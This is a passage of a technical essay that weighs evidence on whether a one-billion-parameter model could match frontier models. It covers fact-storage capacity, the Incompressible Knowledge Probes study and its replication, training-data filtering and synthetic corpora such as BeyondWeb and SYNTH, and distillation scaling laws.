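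The total number of weights can't follow that rule, because $N$ random facts contain at least $N$ bits and a weight of fixed precision holds a fixed number of bits. The total must eventually grow at least as fast as the number of facts. The remaining weights are in the embedding table, which Basareh and colleagues count separately. It has a row of $d$ numbers for every entity, and in these experiments the number of entities grows with $N$, so the table grows roughly as $N \log N$, slightly faster than the number of facts. They also cite a theorem that about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough for $N$ facts, but each weight would have to store about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, which for a billion facts is more than 30,000.

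So the linear rule still holds for total parameters, but its constant is less certain. Basareh and colleagues trained their networks for up to 40 times as many exposures as Allen-Zhu and Li did. These networks saved space on facts that follow from other facts, which Lu and colleagues' networks mostly did not. With enough training, a real model might store somewhat more than 2 bits per parameter, but only a very large improvement would change the comparison with Wikidata.

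### Rare facts in released models

The laboratory rates come from models trained to memorise invented biographies, so they show how much a model could store rather than how much released models do store. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports that in two older model families, OPT and Pythia, increasing the size beyond one or two billion parameters brought almost no gain on "knowledge-intensive" tasks. The models ranged from 70 million to 30 billion parameters, and the experiments date from January 2024.

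The evidence for this is poor. The knowledge test was 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, which mostly require working something out. Every model scored 19 or 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A test that every model fails can't show where the benefit of size stops. By the same reasoning, the threshold could be 125 million parameters, since the smallest OPT model did about as well as the largest. Two of the OPT models score 44% and 50% on MMLU elsewhere in the same paper, but all the MMLU scores there are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the experiment used very few questions. Kandpal and colleagues had found in 2023 that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size in BLOOM, a family from the same period.

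*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides a much better test. Bojie Li, the chief scientist of a start-up called Pine AI, published the paper in April 2026 and revised it after two other researchers found errors. The test has 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't derive from anything else. A typical answer is a founding year, and a model that can narrow it down to the last 500 years or so still needs about nine bits to store the exact one. Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata or ask about individual computer scientists.

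Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each, by asking six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question's tier depends on the smallest landmark that answers it correctly:

| Tier | Smallest landmark to answer | Example | Llama 3.2 1B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway | 87% | 100% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 60% | 100% |
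| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 13% | 99% |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 5% | 96% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 0% | 95% |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 0% | 67% |
| 7 | None | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | 0% | 20% |

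A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted these scores to the sizes of 93 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights), from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With $N$ in billions, the result was

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

The formula gives 24% at one billion parameters, 40% at 10 billion, 56% at 100 billion and 72% at one trillion. It explains 91% of the variation in the scores.

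The logarithmic rise in test scores is consistent with the linear rule from the laboratory, which describes how many facts a model can hold. A model with ten times as many parameters may hold about ten times as many facts, but because obscure facts far outnumber famous ones, most of the extra facts are more obscure than any the smaller model holds. The test has the same number of questions in each tier, however many facts of that kind exist, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of points.

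For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explain only 41%. We would expect this if facts are spread across all the experts, including those that are idle for a given token. Part of the difference may be an artefact, since most of these models have similar active parameter counts, and a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. But the laboratory result also supports this explanation, since Allen-Zhu and Li's mixture-of-experts models lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using 8.8% of their weights at a time.

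Li's choice of questions somewhat favours large models. He dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller landmark model had answered correctly and a larger one hadn't. This removes badly worded questions, but it must also make the relationship between size and accuracy look tidier than it is. Scores in the hardest tier are also noisy. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 scores 18% there, almost the same as GPT-5.5. It can't know nearly as many obscure facts, so its score must come mostly from lucky guesses or lenient marking. Li acknowledges that guesses account for part of the scores in this tier.

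Whether a model knows a fact also depends on how often it appears in the training text, as in the laboratory experiments. For 78 of the Wikidata questions, Li compared the share of models that knew the answer with visits to the subject's Wikipedia page and found a correlation of 0.77. But fame helps with some facts more than others. For the most prominent subjects, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year 47%, presumably because most pages that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened.

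### Whether newer models store more

Karpathy expects better training to fit more ability into fewer parameters. If it also fits more facts, then a recent model should know more than an older one of the same size. Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, by adding the release date $t$, in months, to the formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2\, t$$

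The estimate of $\beta_2$ was 0.0013, or 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33 points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to the Densing Law, a trend found on general benchmarks, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves about every 3.5 months. If it applied to rare facts, scores at a fixed model size would rise by about 1.3 points a month, ten times the estimate.

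Tests that depend more on reasoning do show such gains. Li found that scores at a fixed model size rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 0.58 on MMLU and 0.03 on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. Only 10 models had published SimpleQA scores, vendors report these results themselves, and contamination could account for some of the rise on the older tests. Even so, this large contrast is the best evidence so far that the model sizes needed for reasoning and for factual recall are shrinking at different rates.

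The result is compatible with slow progress. A gain of 0.13 points a month is equivalent to about 27% more parameters each year, and the top of the interval is equivalent to about 84% more. The Densing Law implies a roughly elevenfold increase each year, which the data clearly exclude.

There are two other reasons not to treat this as a law of nature. Li's test gives no credit for a refusal, so a model that has learned to say "I don't know" more often will appear to know less. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scores 60% when it answers at once and 77% when it is allowed to think first. The formula predicts the first score for a model of about 180 billion parameters and the second for one of 2.2 trillion, although the weights are the same in both cases. The model declines most of the tier 5 questions when it answers at once. If newer models are more cautious in general,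 the trend could hide some improvement. Developers may also have made little effort to teach small models obscure facts, since these are easy to look up. In that case the flat trend partly reflects their priorities.

### The replication and the sizes of frontier models

The first version of Li's paper attracted attention mainly for its estimates of the sizes of closed models. Li used the formula in reverse to estimate a model's number of parameters from its score, which gave 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan repeated the analysis with Li's code and found two serious problems.

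The first was in the scoring. In that version, a model lost a point for a wrong answer and nothing for a refusal, so one that guessed often could score below zero on a hard tier. According to the paper, negative tier scores were left unchanged, but the code raised them to zero. Small models often guess when they don't know the answer, so this floor raised their averages and flattened the line relating accuracy to size. On a flatter line, a given difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in size, which inflated the estimates for the highest-scoring models. Removing the floor was enough to cut one estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion.

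The second problem was that some questions were ambiguous or wrong. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400, most of them in the harder tiers. The largest group was about computer scientists who share a name with another researcher. Others had disputed answers. For example, newer surveys changed which peak is considered the highest in Bangladesh. With these questions removed as well, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

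They warned against reading 1.5 trillion as the true size. Both versions of the method gave inaccurate estimates for Kimi K2.5, which has about one trillion parameters. Li's original method put it at 3.1 trillion and the corrected method at 0.68 trillion. The corrected line also fitted the open-weight models less well than the original line did. They mainly concluded that the estimates depend too much on arbitrary choices.

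Li accepted the criticism. He replied that he had produced the paper, code and dataset with AI agents in about four days, without any review, and had known that it was premature. The revision removes the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the floor has no effect. It drops 89 ambiguous questions, which leaves 1,311, and gives ranges alongside the single figures. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is about three times that of Sturgeon and Chan:

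| Analysis | GPT-5.5, trillions of parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 | 3.2 to 29 |
| Sturgeon and Chan | 1.5 | 0.26 to 8.3 |
| Li, revised | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15 |

The revised method fits the open-weight models better than Sturgeon and Chan's combination of a one-point penalty and no floor. But only two of the sizes used in the fit are at or above one trillion parameters, so anything larger is an extrapolation. Refusals also distort the results. Taken literally, the revised figures would mean that Claude Opus shrank from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 538 billion in 4.7 and 236 billion in 4.8, a decline Li attributes to more frequent refusals. The estimates suggest that the leading closed models have between several hundred billion and perhaps 15 trillion parameters, but they are too imprecise to rank models of similar size.

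The finding that recall has not improved over time held up much better. Sturgeon and Chan repeated that test with separate baselines for each vendor and for each model family, without the thinking versions, without the open-weight landmark models, and with and without the floor. In every case the change was at most 0.4 points a month in either direction. They pointed out that this contradicts the Densing Law only for rare facts, which the law was not meant to cover.

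This matters for the third reading of the claim, that a one-billion-parameter model could match the original GPT-4. On Li's questions, gpt-oss-20b scores 43.5% and GPT-4 scores 68.6%, although Patel judged gpt-oss-20b far better than GPT-4. The formula predicts about 43.5% for a model with 16 billion parameters, so gpt-oss-20b is not unusually knowledgeable for its size, despite two and a half years of progress after GPT-4. The formula predicts GPT-4's score for a model with about 620 billion parameters. A one-billion-parameter model would need about 27 years to reach that score at Li's central estimate of the rate of improvement, and more than ten years at the fastest rate in Li's interval.

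A one-billion-parameter model would probably run out of room for facts before it matched a much larger model. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of 620 billion parameters could hold 1.2 trillion bits of facts. Even if it held only 1% of that, it would have 12 billion bits, more than three times what one billion parameters can store at Morris and colleagues' higher rate.

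## Experiments with better training data

If models have to be large because their training text is poor, then a small model should improve a great deal when it is trained on better text with the same size and training budget. Many groups have now run this experiment on models with close to one billion parameters. They report test scores or savings in computation, so to compare their results with Karpathy's claim, we need to convert them into a parameter multiplier. This is how many times larger a model trained on the baseline text would have to be to match the one trained on better text. For a one-billion-parameter model to match a trillion-parameter model, the multiplier would have to be about 1,000.

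### TinyStories and phi-1

Two Microsoft projects from 2023 made the idea popular. For TinyStories, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories using only words a small child would know. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the collection, reports the original result that models with only 1 to 30 million parameters could write coherent stories in which one event caused another. Ordinary models of the time with about 125 million parameters often couldn't. But these stories involve few facts and few kinds of inference. The experiment shows that a narrower subject needs a smaller network, a much weaker finding than Karpathy's argument requires.

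The second project produced phi-1, a Python coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, which Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They asked GPT-4 to judge the educational value of a sample of code files, trained a classifier on its judgements, and used the classifier to select about 6 billion tokens of code. They added about 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5. They pre-trained the model on this mixture, then trained it further on a small set of coding exercises with solutions, also written by GPT-3.5. The resulting model solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. StarCoder, a coding model with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 41.5%.

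Before training on the exercises, phi-1 solved only 29% of HumanEval problems. The exercises looked much like those problems, so critics suspected contamination. To test this, the team removed every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem in meaning or structure, about 40% of the total, and retrained the model. It still solved 45.1%.

The original phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder came from problems similar to its training exercises. Under the broadest definition of similarity, 48 of the 164 problems had no close match among the exercises, and phi-1 solved 14 of these while StarCoder solved 15. Phi-1 still roughly matched a model 12 times its size on these unfamiliar problems, but StarCoder had also learned more than 80 programming languages, so specialisation explains some of the difference in size.

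### Filtering web pages

The simplest way to improve web text is to discard most of it. To build the FineWeb-Edu dataset, the company Hugging Face had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters grade a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a small classifier to predict the grades and ran it on the whole collection. DataComp-LM (DCLM), an open project for comparing training datasets, uses a classifier that needs even less compute because its only input is words and short word sequences. This classifier was trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from good text, which came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and from a collection of instructions and answers for chatbots. The standard version keeps the top-scoring 10% of the text.

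*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared these datasets by training a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens from each and averaging its scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense. The model averaged 8.8 when trained on pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier graded 0 or 1, 11.8 when trained on pages graded 4 or 5, and 13.8 when trained on DCLM. All of these scores are weak, but changing only the training text made a large difference to them.

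*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured how much computation such filters save. A team at Apple trained over 500 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and fitted scaling laws to their scores on ten standard tests. With DCLM's classifier, a model needed 2.6 times less computation to reach the same average score than with unfiltered text. The team's own method, which selects web pages that resemble practice questions for the ten tests, reduced computation by a factor of 4.7.

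The saving in parameters is smaller. The team found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed at about 10 to 12 for every dataset. If that ratio is $r$, then $D = rN$, and the training computation $6ND$ becomes

$$C = 6rN^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{N_{\text{baseline}}}{N_{\text{better}}} = \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{baseline}}}{C_{\text{better}}}}$$

If model size scales with the square root of computation, filtering that cuts computation by a factor of 2.6 to 4.7 lets a model shrink by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, to about half the size. Shrinking a model by a factor of 1,000 would require text that cut computation by a factor of a million. The calculation assumes that the smaller model is also trained on proportionally less text, so it doesn't show what happens if a developer trains a small model for as long as it keeps improving.

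The effect also depends heavily on the test. DCLM's classifier cut the computation needed by a factor of ten on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, which corresponds to a parameter multiplier of 3.2. It saved no computation on PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense. The Apple team suggests that filtering works best when the relevant material is concentrated in particular documents, as scientific explanations mostly are, rather than spread thinly over all kinds of writing, as common sense is.

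### Rewriting web pages

Developers can also keep a page and have a language model rewrite it. To build its Nemotron-CC dataset, Nvidia used classifiers to sort web pages into quality tiers. A model then rewrote the lowest-tier pages once and the highest-tier pages in five styles, including question-and-answer pairs, a condensed version and a Wikipedia-style passage. Rewritten text makes up 1.9 trillion of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens.

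The model that does the rewriting can be small, since the facts are already on the page. When Niklaus and colleagues had Google's Gemma 3 models turn web pages into mathematical word problems, the version with one billion parameters produced slightly better training text than the version with 27 billion (15.3 against 14.8). Variety seems to matter more than polish. SmolLM2's word problems trained better models than Qwen 3's, even though, in a sample of the output, only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions and all of Qwen 3's did. In a larger sample, over three quarters of Qwen 3's texts began with the same word, "Problem:".

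Karpathy expected that refining the training data would require a very capable model. These results suggest that rewriting does not require one, but rewriting is a modest version of his plan because it leaves the facts in and works on one page at a time. Nobody has shown that a small model could separate thinking from knowledge across a whole collection.

The most useful runs for calculating a multiplier come from *BeyondWeb* (2025), by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. The company trained models of three sizes on several datasets and averaged their accuracy on 14 multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests. The baseline dataset, RedPajama, is a web collection with little filtering. Cosmopedia consists of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a language model wrote on chosen topics. DatologyAI's own dataset, also called BeyondWeb, contains selected high-quality pages rewritten in many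 formats and styles.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion, 180 billion tokens | 8 billion, 180 billion tokens | Multiplier for BeyondWeb at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% | 10 |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% | 5.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best rewritten text | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% | 2.4 |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% | |

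I calculated the multipliers in the last column from the models with 3 and 8 billion parameters because these models were trained on the same number of tokens.

 The method assumes that every equal ratio of sizes adds the same number of points. Against RedPajama this gives

$$M = \left(\frac{8}{3}\right)^{\frac{60.8-53.5}{56.6-53.5}} \approx 10$$

A model trained on RedPajama would therefore need about 30 billion parameters to match the three-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb. Conversely, a BeyondWeb model about one-eleventh the size of the eight-billion-parameter RedPajama model would match it. Both estimates extrapolate beyond the sizes tested. Larger RedPajama models trained on only 180 billion tokens would probably gain less from each increase in size, so the true size multiplier could be higher.

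The BeyondWeb result is good evidence for Karpathy's premise. The one-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb beat the eight-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama, with about 30% less computation. The smaller model was trained on more text, but another one-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of RedPajama scored only 50.7%. By the Chinchilla estimate, training on one trillion tokens brings a model of this size close to the lowest loss it can reach, so more RedPajama would be unlikely to close the gap. This counts against the law of Subramanyam and colleagues, which treats better text as equivalent to more text.

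The multiplier again varies by test. The same calculation gives 2 for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, 6 for MMLU and 20 for ARC-Easy. For ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, it gives more than 800, which is nearly large enough to support the claim. But a small change in scores would greatly reduce that number. RedPajama models gained only two points on this test between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and if they had gained three, the multiplier would be below 90. RedPajama probably contains too little relevant text for a larger model to do much better.

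### Wholly synthetic corpora

Karpathy's perfect training set might contain no original web text. The closest public equivalent is SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that the French company Pleias and several universities describe in *It's All Training* (2026). It is built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of which Wikipedia's volunteers list as vital. One model writes questions about each passage, varying their type, difficulty, style and language. A second model uses the passage and a related one to write out reasoning and an answer to each question. The pipeline does this 100 times for each passage. In a fifth of cases the right response is to refuse, hedge or correct the question, because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to always give one. Other parts of the corpus cover arithmetic, editing and creative writing.

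The team trained three identical models of about 600 million parameters, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents. The Wikipedia and PDF models couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the team gave them brief post-training. The SYNTH model still scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

Niklaus and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their comparison, SYNTH scored 10.0, while the better half of the filtered web text (FineWeb's highest grades) scored 11.8 and DCLM scored 13.8.

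Several differences between the experiments may explain this. Their model was trained on only 21 billion tokens, against about 158 billion for the SYNTH team's. Their baselines were stronger because they included DCLM, which is broader than the Wikipedia and PDF datasets the SYNTH team used for comparison. They also gave each model three worked examples and compared the probabilities of the possible answers, which removes most of the advantage of having learned to follow instructions. The baselines and the format of the tests probably explain much of SYNTH's lead in its own paper.

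A comparison with Qwen3-0.6B, an existing model of about the same size, better shows what a small network can reach. Qwen3-0.6B was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 200 times as many as the SYNTH model, and beat the SYNTH model by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 on open-ended ones. SYNTH greatly reduced the amount of training, but it didn't raise the best known performance at that size. Its models also have little knowledge outside the chosen articles. On 600 Wikipedia subjects that SYNTH left out, the largest model in the family declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% on subjects that SYNTH covered. This would be good behaviour for a cognitive core that can look things up.

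*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found less benefit from purely synthetic text. Models trained on rewritten pages alone reached a given loss no faster than models trained on web text, and textbook-style text alone led to notably higher loss in many subject areas. A mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Niklaus and colleagues also got better results from mixtures, but their scores peaked at 60 to 80% synthetic text. The difference may come from what each team measured. Broad training data helps lower loss on varied text, whereas the clear questions and answers that rewriting produces help raise scores on many benchmarks.

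### Whether successive improvements multiply

No single dataset comes near a multiplier of 1,000, but several successive improvements might reach it. Three would be enough if each were worth as much as replacing RedPajama with BeyondWeb. If each were worth only as much as replacing Nemotron-CC's rewritten text with BeyondWeb, it would take eight, or more if the gains overlapped.

The Apple team's results show some overlap. They applied DCLM's classifier to two collections, an ordinary web collection and Nemotron-CC, which already includes rewritten text and has fewer duplicates. These are the average scores of a model with about 7 billion parameters on the ten tests:

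| Training text | 140 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web collection, unfiltered | 56.0 | 63.3 |
| Web collection, filtered | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, unfiltered | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| Nemotron-CC, filtered | 62.2 | 65.9 |

In the shorter runs, filtering alone added 5.0 points and switching to Nemotron-CC alone added 3.5. Doing both added 6.2 points, about a quarter less than the 8.5-point sum of the separate gains. In the longer runs, doing both added 2.6 points, compared with a sum of 3.1.

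The table also shows that the benefit of filtering the web collection fell from 5.0 points to 1.5 when models trained on ten times as much text. This is a problem for small models that train for a long time. About half of the 5.0 points came from MMLU, on which the unfiltered model had at first barely done better than guessing, but the benefit shrank on most of the other tests too. The benefit of BeyondWeb lasted better. At one billion parameters, its lead over RedPajama was still 6.7 points after one trillion tokens, while models trained on less varied synthetic text had begun to lose ground.

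Gains also shrink as the baseline improves, which is why the multiplier for BeyondWeb falls from 10 to 2.4. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* likewise found that rewriting helped less when the source text was already good. A weak baseline makes any new dataset look impressive, so multipliers measured against the best existing data matter most for the future.

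### Whether large models gain as much

A multiplier of 10 means that a small model trained on good text matches a model ten times larger trained on poor text. To catch up with a large model trained on the same good text, the small model would have to gain more from that text. In DatologyAI's runs, the gain was about the same at every size. Training on BeyondWeb instead of RedPajama raised scores by 6.7 points at one billion parameters, 7.3 at 3 billion and 7.1 at 8 billion. The gap between the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models barely changed, from 3.1 points on RedPajama to 2.9 on BeyondWeb. Niklaus and colleagues likewise found gains of 4.7 to 5.2 points from synthetic text in 72 runs with models of 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters.

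Filtering may be different. The Apple team found that small training budgets call for strict selection and large ones for much lighter selection. On Nemotron-CC, with their own method, the best percentage of text to keep was roughly

$$F = 4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations in training. This gives 4% at $10^{20}$ operations and 22% at $10^{23}$. At about $4\times10^{25}$, a budget that the largest training runs now exceed, it reaches 100%, meaning that filtering would no longer help. That is what we would expect if Karpathy is right that junk mainly hurts small networks. But the extrapolation goes thousands of times beyond the largest budgets that the team used for fitting. On the ordinary web collection, the corresponding formula would still keep less than a quarter of the text at that point.

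Frontier developers don't train on raw web text. *BeyondWeb* says the makers of Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 all reported using or benefiting from rewritten or other synthetic data. The multiplier of 10 against RedPajama therefore exaggerates how far the same data would move a small model towards today's frontier. None of these experiments went beyond 8 billion parameters, so they can't show whether the benefit of better text levels off for a trillion-parameter model.

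### General ability and resemblance to the tests

Better scores might only mean that the training text more closely resembles the tests. The Apple team examined this by selecting web pages for one test at a time. When they selected for HellaSwag, the model got the best HellaSwag score in the comparison but scored 28.7% on MMLU, little better than guessing. Selecting for MMLU raised the MMLU score to 53.0% and lowered the HellaSwag score by more than ten points.

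Selecting pages for all ten tests at once avoided these trade-offs among the ten, but not on other tests. The resulting seven-billion-parameter model beat DCLM's model by 1.7 points on the ten tests. On 39 others, it averaged 44.2%, the same as a model trained on unfiltered text, while DCLM's model averaged 46.3%. When the team selected pages similar to a more varied set of tests, the model also did well on tests outside that set. So curation can improve general ability, but only if it targets a broad range of tests.

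Human intuitions about good text were a poor guide to which training data worked best. Models trained on pages similar to Wikipedia articles averaged 55.9, no better than the 56.0 for unfiltered text, and those trained on pages similar to scientific papers averaged 52.6. Pages similar to a set of mathematics exercises raised the average to 60.4. Karpathy may be right that very little of the web resembles a newspaper article, but selecting the pages that do may not be the way to improve training data.

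Rewritten text has the same weakness. When Niklaus and colleagues had a model turn web pages into tables with a question and answer, scores on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, rose by 18.7 points over DCLM, but scores on HellaSwag and PIQA fell. The average covers 12 tests, so the SQuAD gain alone adds about 1.6 points, nearly half of the 3.4-point lead that their best dataset had over DCLM. They warn that text in the benchmark's format is not the same as better training text.

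The most relevant scores for a cognitive core are those on reasoning problems. The Apple team's 39 additional tests include 15 of this kind, among them arithmetic, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Seven-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens averaged 22.5% on these with the unfiltered web collection, 23.4% after filtering, and 22.7% with unfiltered Nemotron-CC. With filtered Nemotron-CC they averaged 28.7%, so filtering and Nemotron-CC helped far more together than separately. World knowledge rose by a similar amount, from 34.7% to 40.0%, and reading comprehension from 62.5% to 70.0%. Better text therefore helped reasoning about as much as knowledge, with no sign that it favours reasoning, which Karpathy wants to keep. Even the best of these models, with seven times as many parameters as his core, averaged below 30% on the reasoning tests.

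## Experiments with training a small model on a large one's output

Karpathy expects a cognitive core to learn by distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). Unlike rewriting web pages, distillation is meant to transfer the teacher's own behaviour, including reasoning steps that web pages leave out.

One method copies the teacher's probabilities for the next token. At each position in a text, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the teacher gives token $a$ the probability $p(a)$ and the student gives it $q(a)$, the loss at that position is

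$$-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 q(a)$$

Ordinary training is the special case in which $p$ is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all the others. To see the difference, suppose the text is "She filled the kettle and made some coffee", and compare two students just before the last word:

| | Tea | Coffee | Soup | Ordinary loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
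| Student A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.74 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Student B | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.74 bits | 2.59 bits |

The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of "coffee", so it is the same for both students, even though student B gives "soup" too much probability for a sentence about a kettle. The distillation loss is twice as high for student B. A student could learn the same thing from text alone, but it would need over 200 sentences with similar openings to estimate the 30% probability to within about three percentage points.

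In the other method, the teacher writes answers, often with its reasoning, and the student trains on them as ordinary text. This gives up the extra information in the teacher's probabilities. But Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that it is the usual method for teaching reasoning, because companies often don't reveal their models' probabilities and different model families divide text into different tokens. Developers can also check the teacher's final answers and discard the wrong solutions.

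A newer variant, on-policy distillation, combines features of both. The student writes its own solution, and the teacher's probabilities provide a score for each token, so the student trains on the situations its own choices lead to, including its mistakes.

### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the first method at Apple. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens from the English part of C4. In one set of runs, they distilled six teachers into students of many sizes, with several computing budgets. In another, they fixed the students and varied the size and training of the teachers. They found that a teacher's size and amount of training affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, $L_T$. Their formula for the student's loss is

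$$L_S = L_T + h\,\Bigl(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\Bigr)^{\gamma'}$$

Here $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The multiplier $h$ depends on the teacher's loss and on the ratio $r = L_T/\widetilde{L}_S$, where $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would reach in ordinary training with the same resources:

$$h = L_T^{-c_0}\,\bigl(1+(r/d_1)^{1/f_1}\bigr)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

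The other symbols are fitted constants. The formula matched the results to within about 1%.

The first term of $L_S$ is the teacher's loss, and the rest is the loss added because the student copies the teacher imperfectly. The bracket after $h$ shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, much as in the Chinchilla law. The multiplier $h$ increases as the teacher improves, because better predictions are harder to copy. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second. The student benefits at first, but beyond some point the second effect is larger and the student gets worse. Larger students do best with stronger teachers. Researchers call the student's decline under a stronger teacher the capacity gap, and Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to a difference in overall learning ability, which depends only partly on size.

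Distillation did not lower the best loss a student could reach. With enough text or computation, ordinary training always matched or beat distillation, and with unlimited text the two methods converged. Distillation was more efficient only when the student's training budget was below a threshold and the teacher already existed or had other uses. That threshold is lower for smaller students, so a one-billion-parameter model trained on trillions of tokens is among the models that gain least. On this evidence, copying a teacher's probabilities on web text would not bring its loss below the floor calculated from the Chinchilla law.

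*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that even a teacher smaller than the student, or trained on less text, can help if the developer tunes the balance between the teacher's probabilities and the actual next token. Busbridge and colleagues used only the teacher's probabilities, after finding that the best mixture of the two gave similar results.

Both studies measured learning from existing text, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the scaling law also describes learning from existing text. A teacher model that writes out solutions changes the text the student trains on, so the loss floor for web text may not apply.

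### DeepSeek-R1 and its smallest student

The best-known early example of the second method is from January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the company then fine-tuned several smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with it. The smallest student had 1.5 billion parameters, about 450 times fewer than its teacher. The table also includes a larger student and OpenAI's GPT-4o, in its version from May 2024:

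| Test | 1.5-billion student | 32-billion student | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 28.9% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 9.3% |
| MATH-500 (easier competition problems) | 83.9% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 74.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 33.8% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 49.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 16.9% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 954 | 1691 | 2029 | 759 |

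The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but remained far behind its teacher. On MATH-500, where their scores look close, it made six times as many errors as the teacher. Taking its most common answer from 64 attempts raised its AIME score to 52.7%, still well below the teacher's score from a single attempt.

The student's weak GPQA score, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, could partly reflect missing scientific knowledge. Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for its LiveCodeBench result, about a quarter as many problems solved as the teacher, because programming problems depend much less on obscure facts. DeepSeek also started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model already specialised in mathematics, so the student's mathematics scores probably overstate how well reasoning in general transferred.

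DeepSeek trained its student models without reinforcement learning, whereas later small models such as VibeThinker combined it with training on teacher traces. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a 32-billion-parameter model, distillation from a stronger model was much more effective than reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME, while the model trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

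### Whether a small student can use a strong teacher

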